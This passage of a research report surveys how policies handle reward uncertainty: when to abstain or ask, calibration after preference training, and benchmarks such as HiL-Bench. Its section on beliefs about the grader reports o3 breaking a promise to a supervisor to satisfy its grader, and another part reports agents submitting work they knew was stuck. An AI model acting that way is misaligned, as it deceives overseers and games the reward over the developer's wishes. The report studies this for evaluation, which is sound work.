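| Avoids them on new inputs too | The same methods, if uncertain answers share features the policy can recognize, or training with an abstain action on varied inputs |
| Changes with evidence about the reward | Training with a hidden reward that changes every episode, or imitation of an assistant that updates its beliefs |

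Down-weighting is missing from the table because it leaves uncertain answers about as common as they were in the reference model.

A system can also respond to uncertainty by continuing to estimate reward after training. Pessimistic best-of-N sampling penalizes each new answer during selection, and the k-of-N experiments recomputed the policy for new images. AssistanceZero's network updates its prediction of the goal as the person acts. A developer should test such systems as a whole. A frozen reward model can give a new answer a low score, but it can respond to evidence about a particular user only if the text it scores includes that evidence.

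### A test protocol

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty responds to reward uncertainty once deployed. In the closest evidence, two examples from Sun and colleagues, the penalized policy answered harmless requests that an ordinary policy refused. The penalty evidently changed the policy, but Sun and colleagues did not vary the uncertainty in these examples.

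A developer could run three experiments on the penalized policy and on a control policy trained on the mean reward from the same ensemble. Both policies should start from the same reference model, train on the same prompts and end at a similar KL divergence, with several random seeds for each. Without the control, the developer might attribute cautious behavior to the penalty when it was already present in the reference model.

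| Experiment | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare abstention with the reward model's uncertainty | The two rise together on familiar inputs only | The policy learned which training inputs were uncertain |
| | They rise together on new inputs, more than for the control | The avoidance extends beyond the training data |
| | They rise together equally for both policies | The caution did not come from the penalty |
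| Change only the evidence about what people want | Behaviour stays the same | The policy's preferences are fixed |
| | Behaviour follows the preferences the evidence supports | The policy updates its estimate of the reward |
| | Behaviour changes when only the amount of uncertainty changes | The policy responds to uncertainty itself |
| Vary the cost of asking | The number of questions stays the same | The policy asks out of habit |
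| | All kinds of question become rarer at the same rate | The policy has learned a general reluctance to ask |
| | The least useful questions disappear first | The policy weighs the value of a reply against its cost |

### Comparing abstention with uncertainty

For a policy with an abstain action, the developer can group inputs by how much the reward models disagree and compare the abstention rates. Each comparison should use inputs whose best answers have similar mean rewards, since a policy may also abstain because every answer is bad. If the policy has no abstain action, the developer can check whether the reward models disagree less about its answers than about the control's. The developer should test with a new ensemble, because training may have favoured answers on which the old ensemble agreed by chance.

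The result can depend on the uncertainty measure. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examined policies trained with direct preference optimization at several values of the KL coefficient β. At higher β, the policies' answers were closer to the reward model's training data, but the scores for those answers differed more across the reward ensemble. A developer should therefore report both ensemble disagreement and distance from the training data.

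An experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* shows how a policy can fail to ask for help at the right time. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so running right earned the same reward as looking for the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it.

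A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as a mentor and chose a move whenever the first agent asked. The researchers tried five rules for when to ask, based on the first agent's uncertainty about its next action. Under one rule, the first agent asked when even its most likely action had a low probability.

All five rules earned more reward than playing without help. But the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five rules, and about as well as two other rules that used an anomaly detector to find unusual observations.

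To find out why, the researchers trained two more policies on the test levels solely to decide when to ask. One received the game image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal representation of the image. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The original agent apparently did not represent the coin, because its training had never required it.

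The same could happen to a language model if its training reward never depended on the feature that later makes an answer doubtful. No threshold on the model's internal state would then detect the problem. The CoinRun rules measured uncertainty about actions, not about the reward, and training never rewarded the agent for asking well. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about action uncertainty, a common substitute for reward uncertainty, and to include random asking in any test.

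Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended this work to 19 environments. They evaluated more than 2,600 policies, produced by 23 methods, for deciding when to hand control to an expert. No method was consistently best, and the policies fell substantially short of the best possible ones.

They also developed a way to choose among such policies before deployment, when neither the expert nor the new tasks are available. They train a weak agent on a small share of the training tasks and use the fully trained agent as the expert. Ordinary training tasks are then unfamiliar to the weak agent, which simulates the fully trained agent facing new tasks after deployment.

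### Confidence after preference training

Preference training can make a language model's confidence a less reliable sign of its uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before instruction tuning and RLHF, which worsen calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes this partly to reward models, which often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct.

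Like preference training, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can also make a model more overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362.

The damage may be small when training is brief. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded the same model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Calibration got worse, but the change was not statistically significant after 750 training steps.

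Confidence is harder to interpret in long tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks, so a developer should report results for early and late steps separately.

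These studies measure confidence that an answer is correct. A model could be well calibrated in this sense and still be overconfident about what the user wants.

### Changing only the evidence about what people want

In this experiment, the developer keeps the request and the possible answers, A and B, the same and changes only what the conversation reveals about the user's preferences. One version of the conversation could include an earlier choice by the user that supports the four reward models scoring A at 9. Another could include a choice that supports the fifth model, which scores A at −1. The penalized policy described at the start of this section would write A and B equally often in both versions. A policy that uses the evidence would write A more often in the first version and B more often in the second.

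That comparison tests whether the policy updates its reward estimate. To test whether the policy responds to uncertainty, the developer should change the variance but keep the mean the same. For example, one conversation could leave all five scores for A plausible, while another establishes that A is worth exactly 7. A policy that maximizes expected reward would treat the two conversations alike. A policy that applied the variance rule with λ = 1/16 and β = 1 would write A 50% of the time in the uncertain case and 73% in the certain one. If the policy can also ask, it should ask only in the uncertain case.

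*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment similar to the first of these comparisons. A simulated user had one of 624 possible sets of preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

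They compared language models with a Bayesian assistant, a program that starts with all 624 possibilities equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice. They also fine-tuned one group of language models to imitate an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and another to imitate the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
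|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no fine-tuning | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, imitating right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, imitating the Bayesian assistant | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Without fine-tuning, Gemma did not improve as evidence accumulated and stayed only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing. Training it to imitate the Bayesian assistant worked better than training it to imitate right answers, probably because the early right answers depended on preferences that the conversation had not yet revealed. The skill also transferred to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online. Direct preference optimization gave similar results, so a model can learn to use evidence with that algorithm if the training examples make the evidence useful.

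Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of the same models in a follow-up study, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They recorded the states that accompany a strong belief about the user, such as that the user prefers low prices, then blended these states into the model's processing of a different conversation. If the model acts on its beliefs, its recommendation should change exactly when the Bayesian assistant's would under the new belief.

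The test gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant scored 0.77, while the one trained on right answers scored 0.52, close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

The model trained on right answers contained useful information about the user. When the researchers read its beliefs from its internal states and used those beliefs to calculate the best flight, the result matched the Bayesian assistant 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own recommendations. For the model trained on the Bayesian assistant, the same calculation raised agreement only from 84% to 86%. Finding a representation of uncertainty inside a policy therefore doesn't show that the policy uses it.

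### Beliefs about the grader

A capable model may recognize evidence in a prompt as a test and behave as it thinks the tester wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoid this by changing the model's beliefs through fine-tuning instead. They train it on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what different parties prefer. The documents do not describe how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply copy behaviour from them.

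Their method also addresses an ambiguity about whom the model is trying to please. A model that learns that its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards a certain coding style may adopt that style for the grader's sake. It may also infer that users like the style. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model. For one copy, the documents say that the grader prefers one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is:

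gap = log-odds of R(grader prefers it) − log-odds of R(other party prefers it)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The log-odds scale keeps the measure informative when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

The researchers applied the method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its programming assignment only by breaking the promise. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set stated the reverse.

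| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was very sensitive to evidence about what its grader rewarded, and it followed the grader even when the documents said that the developer's leadership wanted the opposite. A developer does not want this kind of sensitivity. A developer who sees the policy respond to changed evidence about "the reward" should therefore also test cases where the grader and the users disagree.

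Højmark and colleagues changed the model's estimate of which behaviour the grader preferred, not its certainty in that estimate. A developer could adapt the method by giving one copy of the model consistent documents about what users want and the other copy documents with conflicting findings. If the policy responds to uncertainty, the second copy should ask or abstain more often than the first.

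### Varying the cost of asking

Many policies respond weakly to a cost stated in the prompt, even after training with varying costs. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems, with each prompt stating a penalty for wrong answers that ranged from 0 to 10. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately on each penalty. A model trained with the penalty fixed at its average, 3.6, did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties, which suggests that the variation acted partly as noise during training.

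As *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, a developer who trains with a fixed penalty for errors generally has to retrain or switch models when the seriousness of errors changes. Another option is to let an external rule decide whether to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that telling models to use their confidence in this decision made almost no difference. It proposes a rule that compares the model's stated confidence with the threshold implied by the penalty. If the stated confidence is reliable, the complete system then responds to the penalty even though the policy does not.

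The experiment should measure the policy's total reward after subtracting a penalty for its questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes every extra turn of conversation, K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative total reward because it took too many turns. Danesh and colleagues' benchmark penalizes each step under the expert's control. The penalty is a fraction of the average reward per step, and they test every policy at several fractions up to 1. At a fraction of 1, a policy that gives the expert control of every step earns about zero.

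The developer should also record which questions the policy stops asking as the penalty for asking rises. Suppose one question improves the expected result by 5 points and another by 1. If the penalty rises from 0 to 3 points, the policy should drop only the question worth 1. If it drops both, it has become less willing to ask but no better at judging when a reply is useful.

### HiL-Bench: asking during programming and database tasks

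Preference training may make models less likely to ask clarifying questions. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that RLHF was associated with fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions, and notes that preference training optimizes single replies. A question often looks less helpful than an answer until the user has replied. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) therefore proposes scoring a question by the answers that follow it. Simulated users with different intentions reply to the question, and the score depends on how often the model's next answer is right for each user.

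In *HIL-BENCH*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask questions at the right time during longer work. They introduced gaps into the instructions for 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, averaging 3.8 per task. The gaps included missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. For example, one database request was about "quick pit stops" in motor racing but didn't define "quick". The agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task.

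Agents could ask questions through a tool that gave the missing information only if the question addressed a gap. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the database instructions but could not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

The table shows how often four leading models of the time completed a task in at least one of three attempts, and how many gaps they resolved.

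| Task and model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
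| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The models were capable of doing most of the tasks but did not ask for the information they needed. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude sometimes did, and in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. No model directed more than 57% of its questions at information that was actually missing.

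Reinforcement learning improved this behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a new gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the fraction of gaps found. On 30 held-out tasks of each type, the trained model found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that training taught something more general than the typical gaps in one kind of task.

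These rewards favour asking even when a question is unlikely to help. If we count only the reward for each question, asking raises the expected reward when the chance of finding a gap is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, finding one also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. A developer whose users dislike interruptions would need a larger penalty.

Every training task contained gaps, so the policy never had to learn that some instructions are complete. A developer should test the policy on pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the instructions contain the missing information. If the policy responds to uncertainty about what the user wants, it will ask what "quick pit stops" means when the instructions don't define it, and start work without asking when they give a time limit.
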